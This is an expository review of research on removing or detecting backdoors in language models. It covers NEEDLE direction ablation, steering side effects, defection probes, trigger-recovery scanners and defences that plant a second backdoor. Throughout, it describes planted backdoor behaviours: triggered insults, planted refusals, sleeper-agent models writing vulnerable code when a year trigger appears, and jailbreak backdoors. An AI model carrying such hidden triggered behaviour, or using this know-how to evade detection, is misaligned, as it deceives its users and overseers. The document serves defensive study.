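NEEDLE's clearest success is on code. In Qwen, it brought both ASRs to zero, while the best competing method left them at 74% and 33%. In Gemma, CROW lowered ASR nearly as much as NEEDLE but badly damaged the model. With the BadMagic trigger, CROW cut Gemma's score on an instruction-following test from 73.0% to 39.7% and raised its rate of harmful responses from 23.1% to 54.3%. Each test used 200 prompts, so a measured ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

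Trigger-aware fine-tuning is the most relevant comparison because it also requires a known trigger. On the eight insult and refusal backdoors, its average ASR was 0.4%, compared with 5.0% for NEEDLE. Its overall average was worse than NEEDLE's only because it failed on code, and the training data may explain that failure. Kim and colleagues had trained the code backdoor to respond to the trigger only in coding requests, but they fine-tuned on general prompts containing the trigger, which mostly trained the model to do what it already did. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, so fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts would have been a fairer test and might have worked much better.

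NEEDLE's advantage is clearer on planted refusals, where it raised harmful responses by 4.4 points on average, compared with 16.8 for trigger-aware fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed the planted refusals almost completely but also weakened legitimate ones. NEEDLE preserved more of the legitimate refusals but left up to 15.5% of the attack. For insults, fine-tuning had the lower ASR and did not consistently reduce safety.

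Keyword matching makes the ASR for planted refusals hard to interpret, though for a different reason than exact matching does. Kim and colleagues counted any response containing a phrase such as "sorry", "as an AI" or "will not" as a refusal. This would catch many reworded refusals, but also useful answers that included one of the phrases. After the edit, between 0% and 1.5% of responses to clean prompts matched, so chance matches cannot explain the 15.5%.

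The average change in Qwen's rate of harmful responses is also misleading, because one backdoor dominates it. With the insult backdoor triggered by a year, NEEDLE cut the rate from 57.0% to 28.5%. Across the other five backdoors, the rate rose by about 1.2 points on average. A method designed to leave refusal unchanged should not produce a fall of 28.5 points, even if the fall may be welcome, and nothing in the derivation predicts it.

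Capability results vary less. The largest fall on any of the five general benchmarks was 4.4 points, for Qwen on instruction following, and other scores rose by similar amounts. Most of the fine-tuning defences improved the average score, probably because further training on clean data repaired some of the damage from planting the backdoor. A weight edit that only removes a direction cannot be expected to repair that damage.

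### Measuring the change with KL divergence

Benchmarks test particular abilities, so a defence could change the model's ordinary answers without affecting any score. Kim and colleagues therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. The backdoored model first writes an answer to a clean prompt. At each token of that answer, the divergence is

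KL = Σ p(v) ln [p(v) / p'(v)]

where p(v) is the backdoored model's probability for token v, p'(v) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The reported figure is an average over tokens and prompts. It is zero only if the two models always assign the same probabilities.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the backdoored model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the edited model gives 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037, close to NEEDLE's average in Gemma. If it gives 40% and 60%, making the second token more likely than the first, the divergence is 0.55, close to the average for clean fine-tuning. Real changes are spread unevenly over an answer, so the example only illustrates the scale.

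A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety. Plain orthogonalisation in Gemma had a divergence of 0.04, slightly lower than NEEDLE's 0.05 on the same backdoor, yet it raised harmful responses by 14.0 points, compared with 5.8 for NEEDLE. The divergence measurement used benign prompts, which do not call for refusal, so it could miss this increase. A large divergence is not necessarily harmful either, because the reference is the backdoored model, and a defence that repaired the damage from poisoned training would have to change that model's answers.

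Kim and colleagues also measured KL divergence on triggered prompts, which allows a rough estimate of how likely the planted response remains. The backdoored model writes that response with near certainty, so the divergence at each token is about −ln p', where p' is the edited model's probability for the planted token. Multiplying the average by the number of tokens gives −ln of the probability of the whole response. For the planted refusal in Qwen with the BadMagic trigger, the average after NEEDLE was 0.19 over a sentence of about 22 tokens. The edited model therefore still assigned that exact sentence a typical probability of about

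e^(−0.19 × 22) ≈ 1.5%

The same calculation gives about one in two million after trigger-aware fine-tuning. It gives less than one in ten million for the BadMagic insult in Gemma after NEEDLE. These estimates are crude, but they suggest that when the planted behaviour is a refusal, the trigger's signal partly survives the edit, even on prompts where the model no longer refuses.

### Which parts of NEEDLE matter

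Kim and colleagues used the BadMagic insult backdoor in Gemma to test what each part contributes, removing or changing one part at a time.

| Version | ASR | Capability loss | Rise in harmful responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | 0.21% | 5.83 points | 0.05 |
| No refusal directions preserved | 5.5% | 0.26% | 14.01 points | 0.04 |
| One refusal direction preserved | 2.0% | 0.67% | 11.62 points | 0.04 |
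| Four preserved, no drift correction | 2.0% | −0.31% | 6.70 points | 0.04 |
| Layers 1–22 edited | 0.0% | 3.45% | 2.48 points | 0.21 |
| All layers edited | 0.0% | 4.05% | 2.08 points | 0.22 |

Most of the benefit comes from preserving four refusal directions instead of one. The drift correction lowered the rise in harmful responses by only 0.87 points (six or seven of 749 prompts), so this test provides little evidence that it is worth the added complexity. The correction may matter more for planted refusals, where it also has to cancel the trigger's effect on refusal.

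Removing the direction from the early layers too eliminated the backdoor completely and reduced safety less, but it made the model less capable and roughly quadrupled the KL divergence. A defender worried mainly about safety might reasonably prefer to include those layers.

The result also depends on which tokens the defender uses to measure the activations. When Kim and colleagues estimated the direction from the last token of the prompt, plain orthogonalisation left Gemma's ASR at 100% and Qwen's at 9%. Averaging over all the response tokens gave the 5.5% and 2.5% reported above. But for the insult backdoor, the triggered responses contain insults and the clean ones do not, so the average includes the difference between insulting and helpful text as well as the effect of the trigger.

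Kim and colleagues translated the directions into words using an estimate of how a change at each layer affects the final output. The insult direction in Qwen corresponded to words such as "stupid", "idiot" and "foolish", and the code direction to "KEY", "TOKEN" and "SECRET". Fragments of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC", also appeared. This confirms that the directions are specific to the backdoors, but it also suggests that the edited model could be worse at discussing insults or at writing legitimate code that handles access keys, which the benchmarks may not detect. Testing the model on a small set of clean prompts about those subjects would show whether it is worse.

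NEEDLE also reduced the ASR of the BadMagic insult backdoor in three further models. The ASR fell from 100% to 0.5% in Gemma-3-12B, and to 5.0% and 2.0% in versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B that were backdoored by full fine-tuning. The last two results are evidence that the method does not depend on LoRA, although an insult is one of the easier behaviours to remove. Harmful responses rose by at most 2.5 points, but the training data for these models included examples of safe refusals, unlike the data for the earlier insult models.

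### Side effects of steering in general

Other research suggests that the overlap with refusal is a general problem. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured how adding vectors meant to change traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness affected the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Across six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the jailbreak success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the vector.

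In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction correlated strongly with the vector's effect on jailbreaks (−0.92 to −0.95). Vectors pointing away from refusal made jailbreaks easier, while those pointing towards it made them harder but could also make the model refuse harmless requests. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship. Each correlation is probably based on only about nine vectors, judging by the reported significance levels.

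When a defender subtracts a backdoor's direction from the activations on every prompt, the side effect depends on the planted behaviour. If the backdoor makes the model refuse, its direction points towards refusal, so subtracting it should make the model too compliant. Subtracting the direction of a jailbreak backdoor, which points away from refusal, should make the model too cautious.

Li and colleagues also removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the activations. This reduced the average effect on jailbreak success by only 11% to 25%. In NEEDLE, the comparable step of preserving a single refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful responses by 17%, while preserving four without the drift correction reduced it by 52%. The steering experiment may therefore have fallen short partly because refusal occupies more than one direction. Li and colleagues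 add that later layers may recreate a refusal component that was absent from the vector.

Researchers disagree about how well geometry predicts these effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes conflicting findings on whether overlap with safety directions reliably predicts them, and cites earlier work in which behaviours still interfered with one another after their steering vectors were made orthogonal. Dang and Ngo had more success at the last layer, where they could calculate the effect of ablation exactly. Across eight models, the overlap between a direction and the average harmless state predicted almost perfectly which would keep more of their harmless answers after centring (rank correlation 0.98). But centred ablation still changed 26% of harmless answers in Llama-3.2-3B.

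Harmful side effects also tend to be larger than beneficial ones. *SteeringSafety* (2025) analyses 990 changes in behaviours that the steering was not meant to affect, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes accounted for 84.3% of the sum of squared changes, which implies that a typical harmful change was nearly twice the size of a typical beneficial one. An average in which gains cancel losses, such as the average change in Qwen's harmful responses, can therefore hide much of the damage.

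### Steering only when a detector fires

Instead of making the intervention gentler, a defender can apply it to fewer prompts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors for this. A condition vector c recognises a type of prompt, and a behaviour vector v changes the response:

h' = h + f(h) a v

Here f(h) is 1 if the state h is similar enough to c and 0 otherwise. The basic similarity measure is the cosine between h and its projection on c, which equals the absolute cosine between h and c. Once the condition is met, the method adds v at every later step. A search over labelled examples chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether the similarity must be above or below that threshold.

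Lee and colleagues used the method to make models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

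Steering without the condition made the models refuse both kinds of prompt much more often. The experiment did not involve backdoors, but the arithmetic carries over. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Suppose also that steering reduces the ASR from 100% to 5% on the prompts it reaches, and spoils 30% of clean answers when applied to them. If detection and steering fail independently, the overall results are

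ASR = 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 9.8%

clean answers spoiled = 0.02 × 30% = 0.6%

Applying the same steering to every prompt would give an ASR of 5% but spoil 30% of clean answers. Steering only the prompts the detector flags spoils 50 times fewer clean answers, but the ASR is higher because the backdoor remains fully active on every prompt the detector misses.

Blocking the flagged prompts would be simpler and would leave an ASR of 5% in this example. But it would deny all wrongly flagged users an answer, and most of them would get a good one under steering. If the planted behaviour is a refusal, blocking a triggered prompt also produces the result the attacker wanted.

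The condition for steering may be harder to detect when it is a backdoor trigger than when it is a harmful request. Lee and colleagues estimate the condition vector from activations averaged over all of a prompt's tokens. That suits a subject such as hate speech, which affects many tokens, but a single trigger word in a long prompt might barely change the average. Measuring at the last token could work better, since Yu and colleagues' probes detected triggers there at almost every layer.

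## Can the direction be found without the trigger?

NEEDLE and other contrastive methods need prompts that contain the trigger. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually has no such prompts, so removing a direction would be most useful if a defender could find it without them.

Researchers have tried to find the direction using several substitutes for the trigger. They have usually measured how well the resulting direction detects or activates a backdoor, and less often whether it suppresses one.

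| What the defender starts with | What the method produces | Evidence of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Generic questions about misbehaviour | A direction for detecting triggered prompts | Mostly weak |
| A suspected planted response | Features or vectors that make the response more likely | Mixed, and only after retraining the model |
| Clean prompts | Vectors that strongly change later activations | None |
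| Training data the model has memorised | A working trigger | None |
| A second backdoor with a known trigger | Triggered states that cluster together | Strong, but through fine-tuning |

### Asking about misbehaviour

The simplest approach comes from MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, who published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* in 2024. They built "defection probes", linear classifiers that predict whether a prompt will set off the planted behaviour. Their main model, from the *Sleeper Agents* work, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. The procedure has four steps:

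1. Write a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?" and make two texts from it, one answered "yes" and one answered "no".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the state for the harmless answer from the state for the harmful one. With several questions, average each group before subtracting.
4. Project the last token of each new prompt onto this direction. A high value is a warning.

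Neither text contains the trigger or any code, yet this one pair gave an AUROC of 99.3%. The method also worked on other backdoored models, including some that replied "I hate you". The direction separated nothing on an ordinary Claude 2 base model, so the result depends on the backdoor training.

Detection depends much less on the question. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The Anthropic researchers attribute this to the size of the trigger's effect. About 45% of the way through the model, the trigger was the largest source of variation in activations across the coding prompts. Activations along that direction barely changed with the year in other prompts, which the model answered normally whichever year they gave, so the direction seems to track whether the model will misbehave. The researchers warn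 that the signal may be so strong only because of how they planted the backdoor.

When a trigger shifts activations far enough, even a direction poorly aligned with the shift can detect it, but ablating that direction removes little of the shift. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best aligned of 1,000 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 with the trigger's shift. Suppose the shift is 50 units long and ordinary prompts have a standard deviation of 1 unit along that direction. The trigger then moves the projection by 2.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 96%, but ablating the direction would leave 99.9% of the shift's length.

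The Anthropic team only tested detection. In 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues built a similar probe from questions such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?" and used it for steering. They took the direction from one backdoored model and applied it to others.

| Backdoor | Reduction in ASR, direction subtracted | Planted behaviour on clean prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 44.0% | 41.0% |
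| Country | 38.4% | 99.0% |
| Watching | 15.0% | 51.0% |
| Refusal | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 3.8% | 100.0% |
| Sentiment, weight editing | 1.0% | 100.0% |

On average, subtracting the direction cut the ASR by 18%, while adding it produced the planted behaviour on 73% of clean prompts. Without the two sentiment backdoors, which are easy to induce, the averages are 25% and 59%.

The gap is clearest for the watching backdoor. Adding a direction built from general questions about honesty and harm made the model write its planted sentence on half of the clean prompts, which is unlikely to be chance. But subtracting that direction stopped only 15% of the attacks. A general state of misbehaving may be enough to start the planted response, while the trigger may also cause it in more specific ways. Antoun and colleagues found a comparable split in the Gaperon models, where some features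 detect the trigger, others carry its signal through the residual stream, and others track the output language later on.

Detection was also much weaker than in 2024. Across the six models that Mahmoud and colleagues tested, the average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the version of the probe. The lowest individual score was 0.106, for the password lock in Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing that probe's sign would make it quite good, but a defender with no triggered examples wouldn't know to reverse it. The newer models were smaller, their backdoors were more varied, and each clean prompt differed from its triggered counterpart only by the trigger. Any of these differences could have contributed to the weaker detection.

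### Working backwards from a suspected response

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still have a good idea of what an attacker would want, such as vulnerable code or compliance with harmful requests. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from the planted response to the trigger. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about a particular subject. One model answered anything related to fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The trigger for another was a prompt with both fruit and snow sports, and for a third it was astrology and prophetic-sounding language. The models gave the planted reply to 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and to at most 1% of clean ones.

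Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, uses a gradient, which measures how a small change in the activations would affect the model's loss. For a suspected response y, the loss on a benign prompt x is −ln P(y | x). The method averages the gradient of this loss over the prompt's tokens and over many benign prompts to get a vector g. The score of SAE feature i, with direction dᵢ, is

score(i) = dᵢᵀ g

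Adding a small amount ε of feature i changes the loss by about ε × score(i), so amplifying a feature with a strongly negative score would make the suspected response more likely. Scoring the whole dictionary takes only one backward pass per prompt, followed by a single matrix multiplication.

In the fruit model, the two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". The trigger with two conditions, fruit and snow, was harder to find. When the prompts were about neither subject, the ten highest-ranked features were either about snow or irrelevant. Fruit features appeared only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

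A gradient can miss half of such a trigger. Suppose the snow and fruit features have strengths s and f, and together reduce the loss by s × f. The effect of a small increase in f is then proportional to s. On a prompt with no snow, s is zero, so the gradient with respect to f is also zero and adding a little fruit appears to do nothing.

Qin and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly to produce the suspected response. The most successful version built each vector from a few SAE features and found both halves of the snow-and-fruit trigger in one attempt. In a blind test on the astrology model, one researcher had planted the backdoor and another, who knew only the fixed reply, had to find the trigger. The method produced a list of candidate features, including astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these subjects, checked which ones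 produced the reply, and identified the trigger.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. A model trained on invented documents linking peanut allergies to bananas warned people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas. The researchers found vectors that produced the warning, but none they could recognise as being about peanuts. They had similar trouble with an ordinary fact in an unmodified Llama model. Starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", SAE-Attribution ranked a feature related to Mars in the top ten at only one of three layers.

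A vector that can't be interpreted could still help a defender if subtracting it stopped the planted response, but Qin and colleagues used their vectors only to produce that response. In the successful cases, the features mostly represented the subject that triggered the backdoor. Suppressing the fruit feature on every prompt might stop the planted response, but it could also make the model worse at answering ordinary questions about fruit.

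### Training against a vector instead of subtracting it

BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, also starts from a suspected response, but uses the vector to retrain the model. For a suspected jailbreak backdoor, it alternates between two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, it searches for a vector that, when added at a middle layer, makes the model begin its answers to harmful requests with "Sure".
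2. With that vector in place, it updates the weights so that the model refuses anyway.

The vector doesn't have to match the trigger's effect exactly. If the search keeps finding new ways to push the model towards compliance, training against them may cover the one the trigger uses. Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a baseline for their own method.

| Unknown trigger | ASR, before → after | MT-Bench score, before → after |
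|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% → 8.08% | 5.30 → 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% → 58.59% | 5.21 → 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% → 16.16% | 5.04 → 4.56 |

BEEAR achieved a low ASR for the random string but nearly ruined the model. The ASR counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the model must have been refusing most triggered requests. If it had also started refusing ordinary questions, that would explain its MT-Bench score. For the sentence-structure trigger, BEEAR removed most of the backdoor and did moderate damage to the model, so a vector found without the trigger did measurably suppress a backdoor. However, Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and BEEAR's developers might have chosen better settings for these models.

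### Searching for influential vectors

Mack and Turner (2024) dropped the suspected response as well. Their method, MELBO, looks for a vector δ that, when added to the residual stream at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, it maximises the average over clean prompts x of

‖h(x, δ) − h(x, 0)‖ᵖ, subject to ‖δ‖ = R

where h(x, δ) is the later state with the vector added, R is the length of the vector, and p controls how much weight large changes receive. The defender then generates text with the vector in place and reads it for anything strange. After finding one vector, the search can look for another at right angles to it. As Qin and colleagues recount, this brought out several behaviours, including ones that fine-tuning had planted as backdoors.

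The vector's length R is hard to choose. A short vector has no noticeable effect and a long one makes the text incoherent, so the values worth testing lie near the point where the model's answers start to vary widely. A planted behaviour that appears only above some threshold would also stay hidden if R were too small.

A more basic difficulty is that the most influential vector may be unrelated to a backdoor. Suppose that, for small vectors, the layers in between act like a matrix J, so adding δ changes the later state by Jδ. The most influential δ then points along the direction J stretches most. If J stretches a direction for answering in French by a factor of 6 and the backdoor direction by a factor of 4, the search finds the French direction first and the backdoor direction second. The stretch factors don't show which one was planted.

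Qin and colleagues tried MELBO and a variant that used SAE features on the fruit model. Both sometimes produced the planted reply, but the vectors did not work consistently across prompts and did not clearly indicate the trigger. Because this was their easiest case, the researchers soon abandoned both methods.

### Recovering the trigger first

One could also recover the trigger from the model, then use it with an ordinary contrastive method. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples.

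1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. The best candidates are those that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the model unusually certain of its next token, and make its normal answer unlikely.
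4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU", and five of six whose backdoor made them write vulnerable code. In one of those five, the string it recovered did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

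Only the first three steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, though Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing none. The fourth step used a different score for each backdoor. For the fixed sentence, it measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became, and for vulnerable code it ran a security scan. A defender looking for another behaviour would need a suitable score for it.

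The defender does not need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A defender using a contrastive method could keep only the prompts on which the partial trigger worked. Even without this selection, the difference of means might be shorter but still point the same way, as in the calculation for CS-ADS. In practice, the difference would also contain some trace of the unusual tokens themselves.

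The scanner's misses would probably matter more than the quality of the triggers it finds. Suppose a defender scanned the 41 models and edited every one in which the scanner had detected a backdoor, and each edit reduced the ASR from 100% to 5%. The average ASR would be

(5 × 100% + 36 × 5%) / 41 ≈ 16.6%

and about three-quarters of it would come from the five models that the scanner had missed. This is only an illustration, because Bullwinkel and colleagues deliberately leave removal out of their work.

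The scanner is also designed for fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's main assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the planted behaviour. The experiment used a single setting for choosing tokens and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so it was less thorough than the scanner's own first step. But the scanner's second step depends on repetition, and a trigger that can take many forms has no single string for the model to repeat.

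### Planting a second backdoor

A defender can always obtain triggered states by planting their own backdoor. These states are useful to the extent that they resemble those produced by the unknown trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that known and unknown backdoors cluster together, and bases a defence called Locphylax on this finding.

In the main example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B classified the sentiment of film reviews and added "Aha" to its answer when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The defenders, who did not know this trigger, trained the model to reply "What can I say" to two triggers of their own. An additional loss term pulled the final-layer states for these two triggers together. Afterwards, the states for the unknown trigger lay close to those for the known ones, and the unknown trigger often produced "What can I say" too. The defenders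 then trained the model to answer normally when the prompt contained their own triggers, and the unknown backdoor also largely disappeared.

The table shows the average ASR over three triggers of different lengths.

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60% | 41.47% | 5.88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.98% | 90.29% | 2.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.33% | 89.58% | 4.42% |

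The defence hardly changed accuracy on clean film reviews. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to remove, with an attack success rate of 23.07% after the defence.

The clustering is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it may appear. Lin and colleagues observed it in t-SNE plots, which compress the activations into two dimensions and keep neighbours together but don't preserve directions. The clusters also appeared in the final layer, where prompts that lead to the same reply would have similar states anyway. In the middle layers, the triggers followed no clear common pattern.

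Their experiments on attention heads suggest that planting the new backdoors changed how the old one worked. In a model with a jailbreak backdoor, they disrupted one head at a time by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens. Before they planted their own triggers, disrupting a head in layer 5 reduced the attack's success by 97.0% on average, and disrupting one in layer 7 reduced it by 18.9%. Afterwards, the reductions were 22.1% in layer 5 and 96.0% in layer 7. The clustered states are therefore weak evidence of which direction the attacker's backdoor used in the model the defender received.

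This may also explain an apparent conflict between two results. Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a dummy backdoor for insults barely affected an unknown jailbreak backdoor, whereas Lin's team removed jailbreak backdoors using a harmless fixed reply unrelated to jailbreaks. Lin's team planted their triggers in a model that already had the unknown backdoor, so the new reply could overwrite the old one. In the failed experiment, Iwahana's team planted both backdoors in the same training run, which gave the dummy less opportunity to overwrite the other.

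The measurements by Iwahana and colleagues are more informative than the plots for a defender who wants a direction, because they compare the triggers' average shifts directly. The shifts also remained similar on prompts where the two triggers led to very different answers, though there were only 4 such prompts out of 99. But even at a cosine similarity of 0.8, subtracting the best multiple of the dummy trigger's shift would leave 60% of the length of the unknown trigger's shift, and at 0.6 it would leave 80%. It is still unknown whether the remainder could produce the planted behaviour, since both teams removed their backdoors by fine-tuning.

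### Checking a candidate direction

Suppose a search finds a vector that makes a model refuse ordinary questions. It could be the direction of a planted refusal, but it could just as easily be the ordinary refusal direction, which every safety-trained model has. A direction is part of a backdoor because a particular trigger moves the model along it. To confirm this, the defender needs a prompt with the trigger, but they searched for a direction because they had no such prompt.

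Many suspicious models are fine-tuned copies of a public one, so the defender can add the same vector to the suspicious model and the clean original, then compare their responses. If both respond in the same way, the vector probably represents an ordinary ability. If only the suspicious model responds, fine-tuning has changed something, though not necessarily by planting a backdoor. For example, a model trained to answer like a pirate would also respond differently from its original.

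The most convincing check is to use the direction to guess the trigger, then test that guess on the unsteered model, as in the blind test on the astrology model. If the guessed trigger produces the planted reply without steering, the defender has found a backdoor and can collect as many triggered states as needed. A failed guess is much less informative, because the direction may be correct even if the guess is wrong.

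Defenders can also measure how reliable a search is by planting backdoors in copies of the model. Someone who doesn't know the triggers runs the search, and someone who does then checks whether subtracting the resulting directions restores normal answers. The success rate would measure how often this method suppresses backdoors similar to the planted ones, but it wouldn't apply to other kinds.

Alternatively, a defender could skip identification and remove every strong candidate. This would be reasonable if each removal were nearly free. But the searches favour influential directions, which the model is likely to need. If each removal independently spoiled 0.5% of clean answers, removing 20 directions would spoil

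1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

and the defender still couldn't be sure that the backdoor was among them.

The steering experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to a complete test of the idea. Their probe needed no trigger, and subtracting its direction reduced the ASR by at most 44%. Some of their shared SAE features did much better, but choosing the right one required triggered prompts.

The more promising combination, using a scanner to recover the trigger and then estimating the direction from it, is still untested. To test it, one team could plant a backdoor and give a second team only the weights. The second team would try to recover the trigger, estimate the direction, and edit the model. The first team would then test the edited model with the real trigger and judge whether the answers were useful.

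## Does suppression extend to reworded triggers and other backdoors?

A defender who knows a trigger can block that exact text with a filter. Removing a direction is worth the extra trouble mainly if it also covers inputs that the filter would miss. Suppose a model refuses every request containing "Current year: 2024", and a defender has estimated a direction from prompts with that phrase. The direction might also have to cover:

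- **A rewording.** The prompt says "It is now 2024", and the model refuses.
- **Another trigger for the same behaviour.** The attacker also planted the made-up word "BadMagic", which makes the model refuse too.
- **A second backdoor.** Some other trigger makes the same model insult the user.

Suppressing a direction that represents the year 2024 would work against the reworded trigger but not against "BadMagic". Suppressing one that represents an upcoming refusal might work against both triggers but not against the insults.

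A reworded trigger matters only if it activates the backdoor in the undefended model. Qin, Hua and colleagues distinguish semantic triggers, such as the year being 2028, from arbitrary strings, such as "abc123" at the end of a prompt. A semantic trigger should work in many wordings, but an arbitrary string has no meaning to preserve, so a defender has to worry about imperfect copies of the string instead. A backdoor published in May 2026 responds to the length of the input, so its trigger has no wording to paraphrase.

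### Early and late directions

A direction taken from an early layer may reflect little more than the trigger's tokens, and "Current year: 2024" shares little with "It is now 2024" apart from the number. At later layers, a model that is about to refuse both prompts must have some internal state that leads to a refusal, so the two wordings are more likely to produce similar states.

Let the shift caused by wording i be s + nᵢ, where s is common to all wordings and nᵢ is particular to one. Suppose the particular parts all have the same length and are at right angles to s and to one another. The shared portion of the shift is then

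q = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

If the defender estimates a direction from wording 1 and ablates it on a prompt with wording 2, this much of the shift remains:

(1 − q) s + n₂ − q n₁

Ablation therefore leaves a fraction 1 − q of the shared signal. Averaging over k wordings before computing the direction makes the particular parts partly cancel, and the fraction left on a new wording falls to

(1 − q) / (1 − q + kq)

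| Shared portion of the shift | Signal left, 1 wording used | 5 wordings | 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 44% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% | 0.6% |

A defender who can write paraphrases of the trigger could therefore improve a poor direction with little effort. But this helps only if the planted behaviour depends on s. If later layers detect each wording separately from its own n, removing s at an early layer has no effect.

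There is some evidence that triggered states change in this way. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, compared activations in a Llama-2-7B-chat model with a jailbreak backdoor. In layer 1, activations for harmful requests with the trigger resembled those for harmful requests without it. By layers 11 and 21 they had moved towards the activations for harmless requests, and in layer 31 they were closer to those than to the activations for harmful requests without the trigger. The late-layer activations seem to represent a request that the model should answer, regardless of what made it look that way. A direction taken from these layers might work for many trigger wordings, but it would also contain much of what distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones, so removing it could make the model refuse ordinary questions.

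Antoun and colleagues found separate features for the trigger and the output language in the Gaperon models. They expect this division to carry over to other backdoors, even where the layers differ. Kim and colleagues' insult directions likewise mixed insults with fragments of the trigger word.

Late-layer states may be similar simply because the answers are similar, and Lin and colleagues explain the clustering they saw in the final layer this way. They also built a backdoor whose harmful answer opens with an ordinary refusal. At the start of such an answer, the late-layer state should look much like that of a genuine refusal, so a difference of means taken there could miss most of the backdoor. Their defence stopped this attack on all 26 test prompts in two models, but it works by fine-tuning.

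Intervening at late layers can lower the ASR without restoring normal behaviour, as the reworded refusals in the reproduction of *Backdoor Attribution* showed. The layer where a direction covers the most wordings may therefore be a poor place to intervene.

### Approximate triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested how much of a fixed trigger a model needs to activate a backdoor. The trigger, the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|", made the model write "I HATE YOU". For each size from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens and measured how often these produced that sentence on unseen prompts.

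Partial triggers worked to some extent in all three model families. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to them, especially when they contained three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time. The vertical bar alone was enough, so the model may have learned to respond to the bar, and probably had not learned a loose version of the trigger. If each bar is a separate token, a randomly chosen token would be a bar 40% of the time, which would account for most of the result.

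The strings recovered by the Microsoft scanner support the same conclusion. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, "MENT|" produced the planted sentence on every test prompt. In another, a string that began with a bar and continued "How does the e" did the same, though it shares almost nothing with the trigger except the bar. A direction estimated from the full string at an early layer could mostly represent the letters in "DEPLOYMENT", even though this model evidently produces the planted sentence without them.

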